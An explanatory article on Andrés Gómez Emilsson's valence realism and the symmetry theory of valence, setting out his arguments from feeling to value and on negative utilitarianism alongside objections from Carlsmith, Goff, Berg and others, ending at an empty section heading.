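# Andrés Gómez Emilsson on valence realism and the ethics of pleasure and suffering

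## What valence realism claims

Andrés Gómez Emilsson is a consciousness researcher and the president of the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a small nonprofit in San Francisco. He holds a master's degree in computational psychology from Stanford and writes the blog Qualia Computing. According to QRI's wiki, he founded the institute in 2018 with the philosopher Michael Johnson, who has since left. In an interview with William Joy, published as *Andrés Gómez Emilsson*, he names Romeo Stevens as a third founder and says QRI has about thirty contributors and is chronically short of money.

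Gómez Emilsson's work centres on valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels overall. A warm bath has positive valence and a toothache has negative valence. Philosophers use the word qualia for the felt qualities of experience in general, such as the look of red or the hurt of a burn. Valence matters most directly to hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the best total balance of pleasure over suffering. Calculating that balance requires facts about how good or bad experiences feel. Valence realism is a claim about those facts, not a moral view. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On Consciousness, Qualia, and Meaning with Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2019), Johnson points out that someone can accept that valence is real and still deny any duty to improve it. Gómez Emilsson does tie value to valence, but by a separate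 argument.

### The claim, and the comparison with temperature

Valence realism is the claim that there is a fact about how good or bad each experience feels, whatever its subject reports or prefers. The Qualia Research Institute describes valence as "a real and well-defined property of conscious states". Adam Ford, in his summary of an interview with Gómez Emilsson, uses the word "mind-independent". Since valence is a feature of minds, the word can only mean that valence does not depend on what the person says or wants.

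In the Future of Life Institute interview, Gómez Emilsson imagines someone who rates their state at seven out of ten when it is really a five. The rating can be mistaken only if there is a fact about how good the state feels that doesn't depend on the rating. He thinks people are unreliable at absolute ratings like this but fairly good at comparisons, such as noticing that a piece of chocolate has made them feel better. He also calls valence "pre-agentive", meaning that a being's experience can feel good or bad even if the being doesn't form goals or choose between actions. This is the more contentious part of the view, and most of the objections below concern it.

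Gómez Emilsson compares valence with temperature. Every object has a temperature, whatever it is made of and whether or not anyone measures it. Likewise, every experience would have a valence, whoever was having it. But a metal bar with one end in a fire has no single temperature, because its temperature varies along its length, and experiences can be similarly uneven. His own example of mixed valence, the presence of pleasant and unpleasant feelings in one experience, is a person at a concert who is enjoying the music, needs the toilet and has just been through a break-up. He holds that all this still comes down to whether the person is having a good time. That may be right, but a bar's average temperature depends on a rule for averaging, and a theory of valence would need a corresponding rule.

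### Four separate claims

QRI's writings present valence realism alongside three further ideas, and readers easily take the set as a package:

1. Valence realism: there is a fact about how good or bad each experience feels.
2. Qualia formalism: for each experience there is a mathematical object that describes it exactly.
3. Valence structuralism: features of that object's structure fix the valence of the experience.
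4. The symmetry theory of valence: the structural feature in question is symmetry.

QRI is firmly committed to valence realism and qualia formalism, and calls everything else "an educated guess". This distinction matters because a person can accept the claims up to any point on the list without accepting the rest.

Someone might be sure that a migraine feels worse than a stubbed toe but doubt that either feeling has an exact mathematical description. The facts could be vague in borderline cases, or they could rank experiences without assigning amounts. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Johnson defines a thing as real if mathematics can describe it exactly and it exists in the universe. This definition is far more demanding than the ordinary sense of "real", and valence realism as stated above does not require it.

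Qualia formalism comes from integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's attempt to assign a mathematical object to every conscious experience. A person could accept it and still think that pleasantness follows no pattern across those objects, so that only a lookup table could tell us which experiences feel good. The Qualia Research Institute (QRI) rejects this, reasoning that if mathematics can represent consciousness and valence is a natural kind, valence should have a clean mathematical signature. A natural kind is a grouping found in nature, such as gold, rather than one people draw for convenience. The inference therefore depends on a stronger claim than realism, which says only that there is a fact about how pleasant each experience is. Such facts could exist even if pleasant experiences had nothing else in common, just as every meal in a city has a price but expensive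 meals share no ingredient.

Valence structuralism does not specify which structural feature determines valence. QRI has said that if the symmetry theory turns out to be false, it will look for another. Refuting the symmetry theory would therefore not refute valence realism. The symmetry theory's elegance also does not support realism until the theory has passed some tests.

### The symmetry theory

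Johnson proposed the theory in *Principia Qualia* (2016). Gómez Emilsson credits him with it in Qualia Computing's *On Dark Rooms, Jhanas, Ecstasy, and the Symmetry Theory of Valence* (2021), where he says he was sceptical at first and took about three years to accept it. According to the theory, the more symmetrical the mathematical object behind an experience, the more pleasant the experience. "Symmetrical" is meant in the mathematical sense, that some change leaves the object as it was. A square is unchanged by a quarter turn, and a steady musical chord is unchanged by a certain shift in time.

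*The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview* (Gómez Emilsson, 2020) illustrates the idea with sound, contrasting two notes an octave apart with two notes a semitone apart. A piano string that vibrates 240 times a second (240 Hz) also produces overtones at 480, 720, 960 Hz and so on. The note an octave higher, at a ratio of 1:2, vibrates at 480 Hz with overtones at 960 and 1,440. All of these frequencies are already present in the lower note, and the combined wave repeats every 1/240 of a second. A note a semitone above the lower one, at a ratio of 15:16, vibrates at 256 Hz, with overtones at 512, 768 and 1,024. Each of these is close to a frequency in the lower note but doesn't match it, which produces beats, a rapid throbbing that listeners hear as roughness. The combined wave takes 1/16 of a second to repeat, fifteen times as long as for the octave. In this sense the octave is more symmetrical,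 and most listeners find it more pleasant.

Johnson adds that the harmony that matters is in the brain, not in the sound waves. To measure it, QRI uses a method from the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy, who describes a brain state as a weighted sum of natural vibration patterns in the brain's wiring, much as a chord is a sum of notes. Gómez Emilsson proposes computing the dissonance between each pair of these patterns, called brain harmonics, and adding up the results.

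Pleasure does not rise steadily with symmetry in Gómez Emilsson's account. In the 2020 talk he expects something like white noise to feel neutral, and he describes some of the worst experiences as almost perfectly symmetrical, with a few jarring defects. An octave that goes on for a minute also stops being pleasant, although its symmetry has not changed. He explains this boredom by saying that the brain adds its own dissonance to make us move on. That may be true, but unless someone can measure this dissonance independently of what the listener reports, a defender of the theory can use boredom to explain almost any result from a listening experiment.

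### What researchers have tested, and what "measurable" means

Most of Gómez Emilsson's evidence comes from studies that other people did for other purposes. The most striking is a 2019 study of electrical brain activity in the jhanas, blissful states of deep absorption in Buddhist meditation. The recordings had clear peaks at 5.6 Hz and 11.23 Hz, almost exactly an octave apart. He thinks this would be very surprising if the symmetry theory were false. The result is suggestive, but most repeating waves other than a pure sine have a peak at double their frequency, whether or not the experience is pleasant. He also cites recordings of people on 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful psychedelic, in which different parts of the brain synchronized across a wide range of frequencies. He notes that very unpleasant states could look similar if half the brain synchronized at one frequency and the other half at a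 slightly different one.

The direct test he describes would check whether very pleasant states have consonant brain harmonics. He says a positive result would validate the theory, but a negative one would not invalidate it, because symmetry might show itself in some other way. This is hard to reconcile with QRI's stated aim to verify or falsify the theory, and a test the theory cannot fail is of little use. A much better test appears earlier in the same talk, with two predictions that could each turn out false. According to the symmetry theory, stimulating the brain's so-called pleasure centres feels good because they help the whole brain synchronise. Stimulating them while blocking the synchrony should therefore bring no pleasure, and inducing the synchrony while suppressing the pleasure centres should still feel good.

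Kenneth Shinozuka, a former QRI intern, wrote in *Why We Need to Study Consciousness* (Scientific American, 2019) that the institute was "in the very early stages" of testing. In 2021 Johnson acknowledged that it had no peer-reviewed results on the theory. The three journal papers listed on QRI's wiki deal with other questions. In 2020 and 2021 QRI experimented with vibrations applied to the body, and Gómez Emilsson told Joy that a minor chord in the chest feels unsettling and a major chord cheerful. According to QRI's *Reverse Engineering DMT Phenomenology with Non-Linear Optics*, its work in 2024 and 2025 was largely on models of psychedelic experience. None of this work is a controlled test of whether consonance in the brain corresponds to how people feel.

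Shinozuka defines valence realism as the view that we can measure valence objectively, and QRI says it has built a method for quantifying valence from brain scans. But a method of calculation is not yet a measurement, and Gómez Emilsson concedes that the mathematical object behind an experience is not observable, "at least not right now". In practice, researchers ask people about their experiences. *Integrated Phenomenology and Brain Connectivity Demonstrate Changes in Nonlinear Processing*, a case study of one meditator with more than 20,000 hours of practice, paired brain recordings from 29 sessions with the meditator's own ratings. The study did not test the symmetry theory, but it shows the usual procedure, in which researchers use the ratings to interpret the recordings.

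The temperature comparison helps the realist here. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch, and later used them to correct touch. A brain measure of valence could in principle come to correct self-reports in the same way. It would first have to agree with those reports across many people and many kinds of pleasure and pain, and no measure has come near that. For now, the claim that valence is measurable means that it could be measured in principle, and self-report is the only check on a proposed measure.

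### Objections

*Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?*, a paper for a 2026 conference, argues that it is not. The brain processes pleasantness in partly separate ways for different senses. For example, most of the neural responses associated with pleasant or unpleasant tastes are not shared with those for sights. The part that seems common to all the senses may instead be an abstract signal of value that the brain uses to compare unlike options. On this account, researchers have confused how an experience feels with how the brain ranks it when making choices.

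Gómez Emilsson has a fair answer to the anatomical point. He locates valence in a pattern rather than a place, so different parts of the brain could share it, just as iron and water can have the same temperature. The confusion of feeling with value is a harder problem for QRI. Johnson argues in the Future of Life Institute interview that the many things people value may share one underlying basis, because eating chocolate activates the same brain regions as a religious experience. If those regions carry a signal for comparing options, the overlap shows that people can choose between the two experiences, but not that both feel good in the same way.

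Philosophers also debate this point from introspection. Some hold that all pleasant experiences are pleasant in the same way, a position that Emotion Researcher's *Valence* introduces. Gómez Emilsson allows for high-frequency and low-frequency pleasures but thinks symmetry underlies them all. Bare realism could be true whichever side is right. But if the relief of a passing headache and the taste of a peach are pleasant in different senses, there may be no fact about which is more pleasant, and therefore no single scale.

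Affective neuroscience, the study of emotion in the brain, also has no agreed definition of valence. In *On Valence*, Carruthers describes two candidates. On one, valence is a kind of command ("more of this!"). On the other, which he prefers, it represents how good or bad something is for the organism. Disagreement about what valence is does not show that it is unreal. People disagreed for a long time about what heat was, but they could mostly agree on which of two things was hotter. There is rough agreement about valence too. Gómez Emilsson reports that two dimensions, valence and arousal, account for about 60 percent of the variance in what emotional words convey. People are evidently tracking something, though a statistical dimension can easily summarise several things at once.

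In the strongest philosophical objection, a reader told Johnson online that, for any formal description of negative valence, one could build an agent that pursues states fitting that description and outwardly behaves just like a happy human. The reader asked why those states should be called bad if the agent seeks them out and welcomes them. Perhaps a feeling is good or bad because of its role in the agent's life, which a description of its inner structure could not capture. Johnson replied that such an agent is possible but would be a deeply inefficient computing system, since it would have to maximise dissonance internally while seeking harmony in its surroundings. This explains why evolution would not produce such an agent, but not why its states would be bad. A realist simply has to assert that they would be, and that nobody could tell from the outside.

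Gómez Emilsson has more evidence on his side here than Johnson's reply suggests. Neuroscientists have found that wanting a thing, liking it and learning to repeat it can occur separately, so an animal may be driven towards something it does not enjoy. Valence is therefore not just whatever a creature pursues. But the experimenters recognise liking by its effects, such as facial reactions, so their findings do not show that valence could be independent of every function. QRI suggests that people who seek out pain are, in the vast majority of cases, masking something worse, misjudging how the pain will feel, or after the heightened state that follows, as with very spicy food.

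A more radical critic denies that there are any deep facts about how experiences feel. We can in principle explain why people talk about raw, private pain by tracing what happens in their brains, without assuming that anything fits that description. Whether a given creature is really suffering might then depend on what we choose to mean by "suffering", just as whether a virus is alive depends on what we mean by "alive". If so, realism about hedonic welfare is false, and so is valence realism. Johnson's main reply is that treating experience as real and exact will lead to successful predictions, as treating electricity that way once did. The predictions he has in mind come largely from the symmetry theory and have not yet been confirmed. Gómez Emilsson relies more on introspection. He told the Future of Life Institute that people can be deceived about what an experience is about but not about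 how it presents itself. A year later he warned his audience that people who study their own experience make many mistakes and deceive themselves. Both claims may be true, but the warning weakens the case for treating introspection as proof.

### Berg's rival account

One can also hold that valence is real but that QRI is wrong about what it is. Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, identifies valence with goal-relative prediction error, a signal of whether things are going better or worse than expected given what the system is trying to achieve. Berg starts from a standard formula in reinforcement learning, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward just received, V(s′) is the further reward the system now expects, γ discounts that future reward, and V(s) is what the system had expected beforehand. An agent that expected 5, gets 8 and expects nothing more has an error of +3.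 Berg claims that this sort of signed evaluation is the good feeling itself rather than a cause of it, in the way that heat is the motion of molecules.

The best evidence for this comes from cases where the stimulus stays the same but the person's needs or expectations change. Cool water is pleasant to someone overheated and unpleasant to someone chilled. In one experiment that Berg cites, volunteers received the same heat and the same dose of a painkiller throughout, but positive expectations doubled the drug's benefit and negative ones eliminated it. The symmetry theory can accommodate such results by supposing that the same water produces different patterns in different brains, but it does not predict them.

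Berg's account also has a gap. An agent that expects to lose 10 and does lose 10 has a prediction error of zero, yet Berg accepts that it feels bad because its goal is being thwarted. Valence must then be something other than the error in the formula. Gómez Emilsson would add that if valence depended on goal-seeking, it should fade when people stop pursuing goals, and he points to deep meditation, where people report some of the most intense bliss. Berg could answer that the brain keeps evaluating even then.

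The two accounts also differ over which things can feel. Berg's implies that a thermostat feels nothing, because it does not learn, and that AI systems may well feel something during training. QRI tentatively considers present digital computers unlikely to be conscious. An experiment could in principle distinguish the accounts by changing the harmony of someone's brain activity without changing their goals and expectations, then checking whether the feeling changes.

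## Why he thinks value lies in how experience feels

Even if valence realism is true, facts about how experiences feel may not give anyone a reason to act. The philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. Philosophers call the problem of justifying this step the is-ought problem. Gómez Emilsson's main answer to it is *Thoughts on the 'Is-Ought Problem' from a Qualia Realist Point of View* (2018), a reply to a friend who couldn't see why anyone "should" care about human welfare. The friend understood advice of the form "help others if you want to be happy", but not how reasoning could settle what our most basic values ought to be.

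The essay is a list of seven observations, not a proof. Its main line of argument comes to five premises:

1. Any "ought" must concern experiences, because nothing else affects anybody.
2. A being that feels no pleasure or pain gives us no reason for concern, even if it sees colours.
3. Extreme states, such as the pain of kidney stones, reveal their goodness or badness to whoever has them.
4. Describing such a state mathematically does not remove that quality.
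5. Other subjects' states are as real as one's own.

He concludes that claims about what ought to be often, though not always, have the same status as claims of fact, at least among beings who can have the same feelings. He concedes that a description of causes and structures lets us infer only more causes and structures, and that he has no "silver bullet argument" against the view that "ought" is just a manner of speaking. He expects a future science of consciousness to show where ethical imperatives arise, if they do.

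### The experience machine and wireheading

Gómez Emilsson defends the first premise by saying he has yet to find an argument for caring about things that have no effect on any state of consciousness. Other defenders of hedonism argue similarly. In a conference talk, Andrew Moore (2026) discusses recent arguments from an "experience requirement", roughly the idea that nothing can be good or bad for you unless it affects your experience.

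The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people whatever experiences they like while they float in a tank. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a pointed version in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022). Phoebe, a physicist with a loving family, has signed a public statement that nobody may put her in such a machine. Her neighbour Allan kidnaps her in her sleep and puts her in one anyway, leaving her family an unconscious replica they will never be able to tell from her. Phoebe now has more pleasure and less pain, but her beliefs about physics are false and her simulated family feels nothing. Most people think Allan has wronged her terribly.

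A hedonist can reply that kidnapping nearly always causes misery, so our horror is usually justified, even though this case is a rare exception. That may explain some of the reaction. But as Carlsmith describes the intuition, it concerns Phoebe's refusal, not her pleasure, and it survives when we remind ourselves that she feels better. The case is therefore the kind of argument Gómez Emilsson says he has not met. The kidnapping improves Phoebe's experience, so its effect on her experience can't be what makes it wrong.

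He has written more about wireheading, which originally meant stimulating the brain's pleasure centres through an electrode. Critics of hedonism argue that if only feeling matters, the ideal life is a wire in the head, which they consider absurd. He has complained that many of these critics confuse pleasure with reward. Wanting can occur without liking, so a rat that keeps pressing a lever and neglects its food may not be enjoying itself. This is a fair reply to anyone who finds wireheading repellent because they picture a compulsive rat. But he did not always observe the distinction himself. In *Wireheading Done Right* (2016), he described electrical stimulation of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, as a source of bliss that doesn't seem to fade.

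In that essay, Gómez Emilsson accepts wireheading as a goal and considers how to do it well. He distinguishes fast euphoria (stimulants, exercise, anticipation), slow euphoria (opioids, a hug) and spiritual euphoria (meditation, psychedelics, philosophy). He describes three ways to go wrong. Drug users ignore the brain's negative feedback, so the pleasure shrinks and withdrawal follows. People who get around the feedback, with electrodes for example, may become stuck in one kind of euphoria and lose interest in everything else. Others may give up on feeling altogether to compete, and become what he calls pure replicators, agents that copy themselves with no regard for how anyone's experience feels.

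His remedy is to re-engineer the brain so that feeling one kind of euphoria makes that kind temporarily harder to reach and the next kind easier. He imagines two people, Leona and Link, who are full of drive in the morning, have psychedelic-like creative states in the afternoon and are deeply relaxed at night. They keep learning and stay economically competitive.

The proposal makes permanent happiness look much less like a stupor, but it doesn't address Phoebe's case. Gómez Emilsson wants his wireheads to have an accurate picture of the world, but the reason he gives is that they need one to survive. If a machine could keep them safe, that reason would no longer apply. At one point he sets aside "issues of authorship and agency", which are the issues Phoebe's case raises.

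### From experience to valence

The claim that only experience matters does not imply that only valence matters. Someone might think that understanding a proof, or seeing a colour for the first time, has value beyond the pleasure it brings. The argument needs the second premise to rule this out.

Gómez Emilsson starts with philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave as we do but experience nothing. He thinks it makes no sense to care about them, "no matter how much they scream at you", or about a being that sees colours but can't suffer. But the reason for ignoring a zombie is that there is nobody there to affect. That reason doesn't apply to a being that experiences colour, so his claim about that being needs a separate defence, which the essay doesn't give.

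The obvious defence, that nothing we did to such a being could hurt it, sounds much more plausible if the being is passive than if it has plans. The philosopher David Chalmers has imagined "Vulcans", conscious creatures who feel no pleasure or pain but think and pursue goals, and holds that they would still have moral status. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, defends a more general view, on which either autonomy or the capacity for welfare can give a being moral standing. On this view, a being could be autonomous, and so matter morally, without having any welfare.

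Even if the second premise is true, it doesn't close the gap. If the colour-seeing being doesn't matter, then valence is necessary for mattering, but it need not be the only thing that matters in beings who have it. A car is useless without an engine, but the brakes still matter in a car that has one. Phoebe's autonomy might likewise matter in its own right, even if it wouldn't matter in a creature that couldn't suffer.

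### Feeling that something ought not to be

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Gómez Emilsson says that when you touch a hot stove, the pain comes with a sense that "reality needs you to recoil from this", and there is somewhere to recoil to. In a cluster headache, an extraordinarily painful disorder, every direction feels wrong. He thinks philosophers miss this because they reason from everyday states in which they feel rather little, and he would like to see them discuss the is-ought problem on MDMA. He is more certain of the "ought not to be" in agony than of the "ought to be" in bliss, so he leans towards negative utilitarianism, the family of views that give reducing suffering complete or overriding priority.

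Few people who have had kidney stones would deny that the pain feels as if it ought not to exist. But feeling that something ought not to exist doesn't normally make it true. A severely depressed person can feel crushing guilt despite having done nothing wrong. Extreme bliss can also mislead, and Gómez Emilsson himself warns in the wireheading essay that spiritual euphoria can leave people with bizarre beliefs.

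His best reply is that the badness of agony is the feeling itself, not something the feeling represents. The depressed person is wrong about having done something terrible, but not about how terrible the guilt feels. Rawlette (2008) worked out this position in detail in *Normative qualia and a robust moral realism*, arguing that all good experiences share a felt quality that only the word "goodness" describes accurately. If that is right, an experience that seems bad is bad, just as a pain that seems to hurt does hurt.

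Carlsmith is willing to grant that we have this sort of direct access to our own feelings, but still thinks the argument fails. However intimately you know pleasure, you have only learned another fact about what the world contains. If goodness is something beyond the natural world, knowing the feeling doesn't give you access to it. If goodness is part of the natural world, we still have to work out which part the word "good" refers to, and knowing pleasure well doesn't tell us that pleasure is the right part, let alone the only one.

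Gómez Emilsson has an answer to the second half of this. He holds that all meaning rests on "felt sense", the raw way a concept feels before we put it into words. "Ought not" would then get its meaning from experiences like the burn, which would explain why it applies to the burn. But other things come with a felt "ought not" too. In Carlsmith's example, Phoebe has a neighbour, Wendell, who sees the kidnapping and wants to take an axe to the tank. Wendell has a strong felt sense that this ought not to be happening, and it isn't about anybody's pain. If felt sense fixes what "ought not" means, Wendell's feeling should count as much as the burn, so Gómez Emilsson needs some other reason to count only the feelings in pleasure and pain.

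Work on what unpleasant feelings convey makes the inference from feeling to duty look even weaker. Martínez and Barlassina (2026) argue in *The informational profile of valence* that unpleasant states work as commands and not as evaluations. "Reality needs you to recoil from this" sounds like a command. Commands are neither true nor false, so on this account the hurt of the burn is a command to stop and doesn't represent anything as bad. Carruthers's preferred view, which concerns badness for the organism's survival and reproduction, doesn't support the inference either, because that kind of badness is not a moral matter.

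### Meditators who call value an illusion

Some experienced meditators report that watching a pain closely enough, in thirty fragments a second, reveals that its badness was an illusion. Gómez Emilsson says he is ambivalent about this, but by default he compares meditation to opioids. People on a strong opioid still feel a dull, contained discomfort but no longer mind it much. The drug has changed the pain, and nobody says it has given them insight into pain's true nature. He suggests that meditation also changes the pain. Opioids confine it to a small region of the felt body, while rapid noticing confines it to a short stretch of time, before its echoes can build up into further suffering.

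The comparison works against the meditators' inference, since being able to dissolve the badness of a pain doesn't show that it wasn't there before. It is less convincing as a reason to dismiss their testimony. He says they speak from a state that has lost touch with the quality that makes experience good or bad, but they could reply that people in agony have lost touch with something too. And he usually recommends close attention as the way to find out what an experience is like. He also concedes that it is very problematic for one state of consciousness to refer to another at all, let alone judge it. As a thought experiment, he imagines a superintelligence that could enter any state and rank them all side by side, which no human being can do, whether in agony or in meditation.

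### Equations and other people

The fourth premise is a reply to the objection that reducing bliss to an equation leaves only a neutral fact and no morality. Gómez Emilsson argues that "reduction cuts both ways". He regards the mathematical description and the feeling as two aspects of one thing, so if a mystical experience is just chemicals, then chemicals can be a mystical experience. This seems right, since describing a toothache exactly doesn't stop it hurting. But the premise shows only that reduction takes nothing away from the experience, so it can't persuade someone who doubts that the hurt contained an "ought" in the first place.

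The fifth premise extends the argument to other people by holding that suffering is no less real when it occurs in a different brain. Gómez Emilsson compares this to relativity, in which no "here and now" is more real than another. An egoist can accept the premise and still ask why someone else's pain should give them a reason to act. Gómez Emilsson's more ambitious answer is Open Individualism, the view that all experience belongs to one subject, which makes the other person's pain the egoist's own. This would answer the egoist, but few people accept Open Individualism, and it is a much larger claim than the premise it supports.

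### Goff's argument, and Johnson's caution

The philosopher Philip Goff, in *You Can't be Both a Qualia Realist & a Moral Anti-Realist*, offers an argument meant to make the sceptic concede, which the 2018 essay lacks. Goff imagines Inverted Ian, who lives in a world where pain attracts and pleasure repels. Eating is agony for Ian, and the agony makes him eat more. Being stabbed feels delightful, so he avoids it. He has no further goal that would explain this, and he looks normal from the outside.

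Goff thinks there is something absurd about Ian and sees two ways to explain the absurdity. Perhaps Ian is a contradiction, like a married bachelor, because "pain" just means a state that makes you avoid things. Goff calls this analytic functionalism, and anyone who takes qualia seriously rejects it. Otherwise, Ian is absurd because he does the opposite of what he has reason to do. In that case, pain gives us an objective reason to avoid it, and the moral sceptic is wrong. So you can't believe in qualia, deny objective value and still find Ian absurd.

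Readers of Goff's article suggested ways out of his dilemma. Ian may be merely unfamiliar, like a tree with blue leaves, or absurd only by our standards. Another option is a mixed view, on which colours are pure feels but part of what makes a feeling unpleasant is that it repels us. That would make Ian impossible without defining all experience by behaviour. Gómez Emilsson can't take the mixed view, because he holds that valence doesn't depend on goals or choices, so the dilemma is harder for him to escape than for most people. He would presumably welcome Goff's conclusion, but it is only that your own pain gives you *a* reason, which other considerations may outweigh. It doesn't show that nothing else gives you reasons, or that a stranger's pain gives you one.

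Johnson is more careful to keep valence research separate from ethics. He says he deliberately did not present the symmetry theory as a moral hypothesis, because he thinks researchers should find out what is real before turning to ethics. He describes himself as closer to a virtue ethicist, though he says some of his colleagues at QRI are committed hedonistic utilitarians. He did use ethics to justify the research when he presented *Principia Qualia* to effective altruists, arguing that nobody can do utilitarian calculations, or estimate how much wild animals suffer, without a good theory of valence. The two positions are compatible, because a theory of valence could be very useful to a utilitarian without implying utilitarianism.

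### The 2026 essay on value

Gómez Emilsson returned to the question on his blog in *Expression, Support, and Perseverance*, which dates from 2026, judging by the work it cites. Disputes about whether AI systems are conscious prompted the essay, but its proposal is about value in general. He separates the expression of value, which happens in experience, from two things that make it possible. Support consists of the other experiences that bring valuable ones about. Perseverance covers whatever keeps those conditions stable, including things that feel nothing, such as chairs and computers.

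He is now more cautious about the first premise. He no longer assumes that every "ought" concerns experience, but says experience is the only thing we know of that has value in itself, and possibly the only such thing we could know of. He is also agnostic about whether hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, is the best expression of value. He says the best may instead look more like a complex civilisation with varied experiences.

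This softens his position, but less than it first appears to. He says he doubts hedonium because valuable experiences need support, and a hedonist can agree that chairs and civilisations are useful. If hedonium could sustain itself, that reason would no longer apply.

People who master the jhanas could have pleasure more or less whenever they like, yet they still value other things, which is more awkward for his view. He suggests that they may get used to the bliss, or that the jhanas reduce craving, including the craving for more jhana. Either explanation would leave hedonism intact. But he also wants to learn about value by observing what people prefer once they have a wide range of experiences to compare. If they keep choosing family and physics over bliss, he will have to count that against hedonism or conclude that the best-informed judges are mistaken.

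## Suffering, happiness and his relation to negative utilitarianism

People who agree that only the quality of experience matters can still disagree about how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. Classical utilitarians weigh the two equally, so they think enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering, even if the happiness goes to someone else. Negative utilitarians give reducing suffering complete or overriding priority. Gómez Emilsson leaned towards the negative view in 2018 without committing to it, and later called himself agnostic.

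### The forms of negative utilitarianism

Absolute negative utilitarianism holds that only suffering counts and that we should minimize it. In the lexical form, happiness counts too, but only for choosing between options with equal suffering. Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism gives this priority only to severe suffering, so happiness can outweigh a stubbed toe, but no amount of it can outweigh torture.

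Weak negative utilitarianism, as defined by the philosopher Toby Ord and reproduced on the ethics website Socrethics, counts both suffering and happiness but gives suffering more weight, at some exchange rate. At three to one, for example, it would take three units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering. This is negative utilitarianism only in a loose sense, since enough happiness can still outweigh any amount of suffering. The exchange rate also requires units, and neither suffering nor happiness has an obvious one. A moderate version applies the extra weight only when one person suffers and another benefits, not when people trade pains for pleasures within their own lives.

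All these views belong to a wider family that Knutsson and Vinding call suffering-focused ethics. People who hold such views needn't be utilitarians. They might combine a strong duty to reduce suffering with respect for people's rights, or hold, as Ohlsson did in 1979, that nobody may benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if someone else would die or suffer unbearably as a result.

The differences matter because a good objection to one form may not apply to another. Knutsson and Vinding quote the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who considers a world of billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom will have a brief toothache. Hurka objects that negative utilitarianism implies we should create nothing rather than create that world. This is a serious problem for the absolute and lexical forms, under which no amount of happiness can outweigh the toothache. Forms that give priority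 only to severe suffering avoid it, because a toothache falls well below any sensible threshold. So do forms that weigh suffering against happiness, because the ecstasy is greater at any ordinary exchange rate.

### What he has said since 2018

In his October 2018 reply on the is-ought problem, Gómez Emilsson reported a "tendency (though no strong commitment) towards negative utilitarianism". He was surer of the "ought not" in agony than of the "ought" in bliss.

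In January 2021, on the Utilitarian Podcast's *The Future of Consciousness* (2021), he discussed valence as the basis for morality, a starting point that classical and negative utilitarians can share. By December he sounded more neutral between them. *Moral seriousness and cooperation* (2021), a post on a personal blog, quotes him as "agnostic" about which view is true. He thought there was a right answer and that understanding valence would probably reveal it. He added that in his experience negative utilitarians were more "morally serious" than classical ones.

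That remark praises the people but is not an argument for or against the theory. The blogger, who had learnt a great deal from friends in Switzerland who leaned towards negative utilitarianism, agreed only in part. The blogger thought that many of them become too focused on suffering, and that some discount the good in the world so heavily that they make a wonderful future less likely.

Gómez Emilsson's later writing focuses on suffering but doesn't ignore happiness. In December 2025 he published *12+ Reasons to Donate to ClusterFree*, an appeal for a campaign to give people with cluster headaches legal access to psychedelic treatment. It includes a rough scale of ways to help another person, on which each step is worth ten times the one before. Preventing someone's cluster headaches for life ranks highest, at 10<sup>12</sup>, followed by permanently raising someone's everyday well-being,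 at 10<sup>11</sup>. Taken literally, the scale implies that giving ten people that lasting rise does as much good as sparing one person cluster headaches. Someone who gave suffering lexical priority could accept this only if the rise in well-being were valuable because it removed suffering, and Gómez Emilsson doesn't present it that way.

The same mixture appears in a fictional inaugural address he wrote for himself as president of an imaginary republic in 2032. He declares the elimination of extreme suffering "our highest priority" and gives $2 billion to a commission on cluster headaches, but he gives $5 billion to a centre for studying profoundly positive experiences. The address is a joke, so it is weak evidence of his views, but a strict negative utilitarian would probably have divided the money differently.

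He ends his 2026 essay, *Expression, Support, and Perseverance*, by asking for institutions and machines that start out agnostic about the nature of value and try to make progress on the question before anyone makes irreversible choices. This is his 2021 position with more emphasis on caution.

### Does greater certainty support priority for suffering?

Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that an hour of agony ought not to exist, and 60 percent sure that an hour of equally intense bliss ought to. If they weigh each hour by their confidence, the agony counts one and a half times as much as the bliss, so two hours of bliss would outweigh one of agony. The reason he gave in 2018 therefore supports an exchange rate, as in the weak form, but not the claim that happiness can never outweigh suffering. The rate would move towards one to one if he became surer that bliss ought to exist.

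People who do make that claim often appeal to what agony is like. *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, an online essay from 2021, replies that human brains are bad at multiplying. Someone in immense misery may conclude that nothing could counterbalance it, when they have perceived only that it is very bad. I think this is a good reply to anyone who infers lexical priority from the pain of a kidney stone, though it would apply equally to someone on MDMA who concluded that the bliss was worth any amount of suffering.

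His certainty may also reflect the function of pain rather than its moral importance. Pain has to interrupt whatever an animal is doing, while bliss gives it no reason to do anything differently. So we would expect the "ought not" in agony to feel more insistent than the "ought" in bliss, even if the two mattered equally.

Knutsson and Vinding think the urgency of suffering is morally important in itself. They point out that we speak of an emergency when people are suffering, not when contented people could be happier still. Gómez Emilsson likewise quotes a cluster headache patient who called the condition "a major ethical emergency". But something can be more urgent and yet much less important, as a ringing phone is compared with a pension.

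Knutsson and Vinding also find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake. When they imagine empty space, they see nothing missing from it. Gómez Emilsson has some doubt about the value of bliss, but he doesn't conclude that it has none.

### David Pearce

The philosopher David Pearce, author of *The Hedonistic Imperative*, is a useful comparison because Gómez Emilsson borrows much from him. Pearce is a committed negative utilitarian. He thinks making happy beings happier would be good but not a moral duty.

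Despite the gloomy name of his theory, Pearce wants to replace pain with "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". People would still feel better or worse as their circumstances changed, so their feelings could guide them, but even the worst feelings would be pleasant. Gómez Emilsson shares this aim and, in his 2026 essay, extends it to any conscious machines that people decide to build.

Gómez Emilsson and Pearce could therefore work together for a very long time before their theories required different actions. Once nobody suffered, Pearce's moral task would be finished, but if classical utilitarianism is true, which Gómez Emilsson leaves open, there would still be a great deal of happiness to create.

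### Pleasure and pain in the same experience

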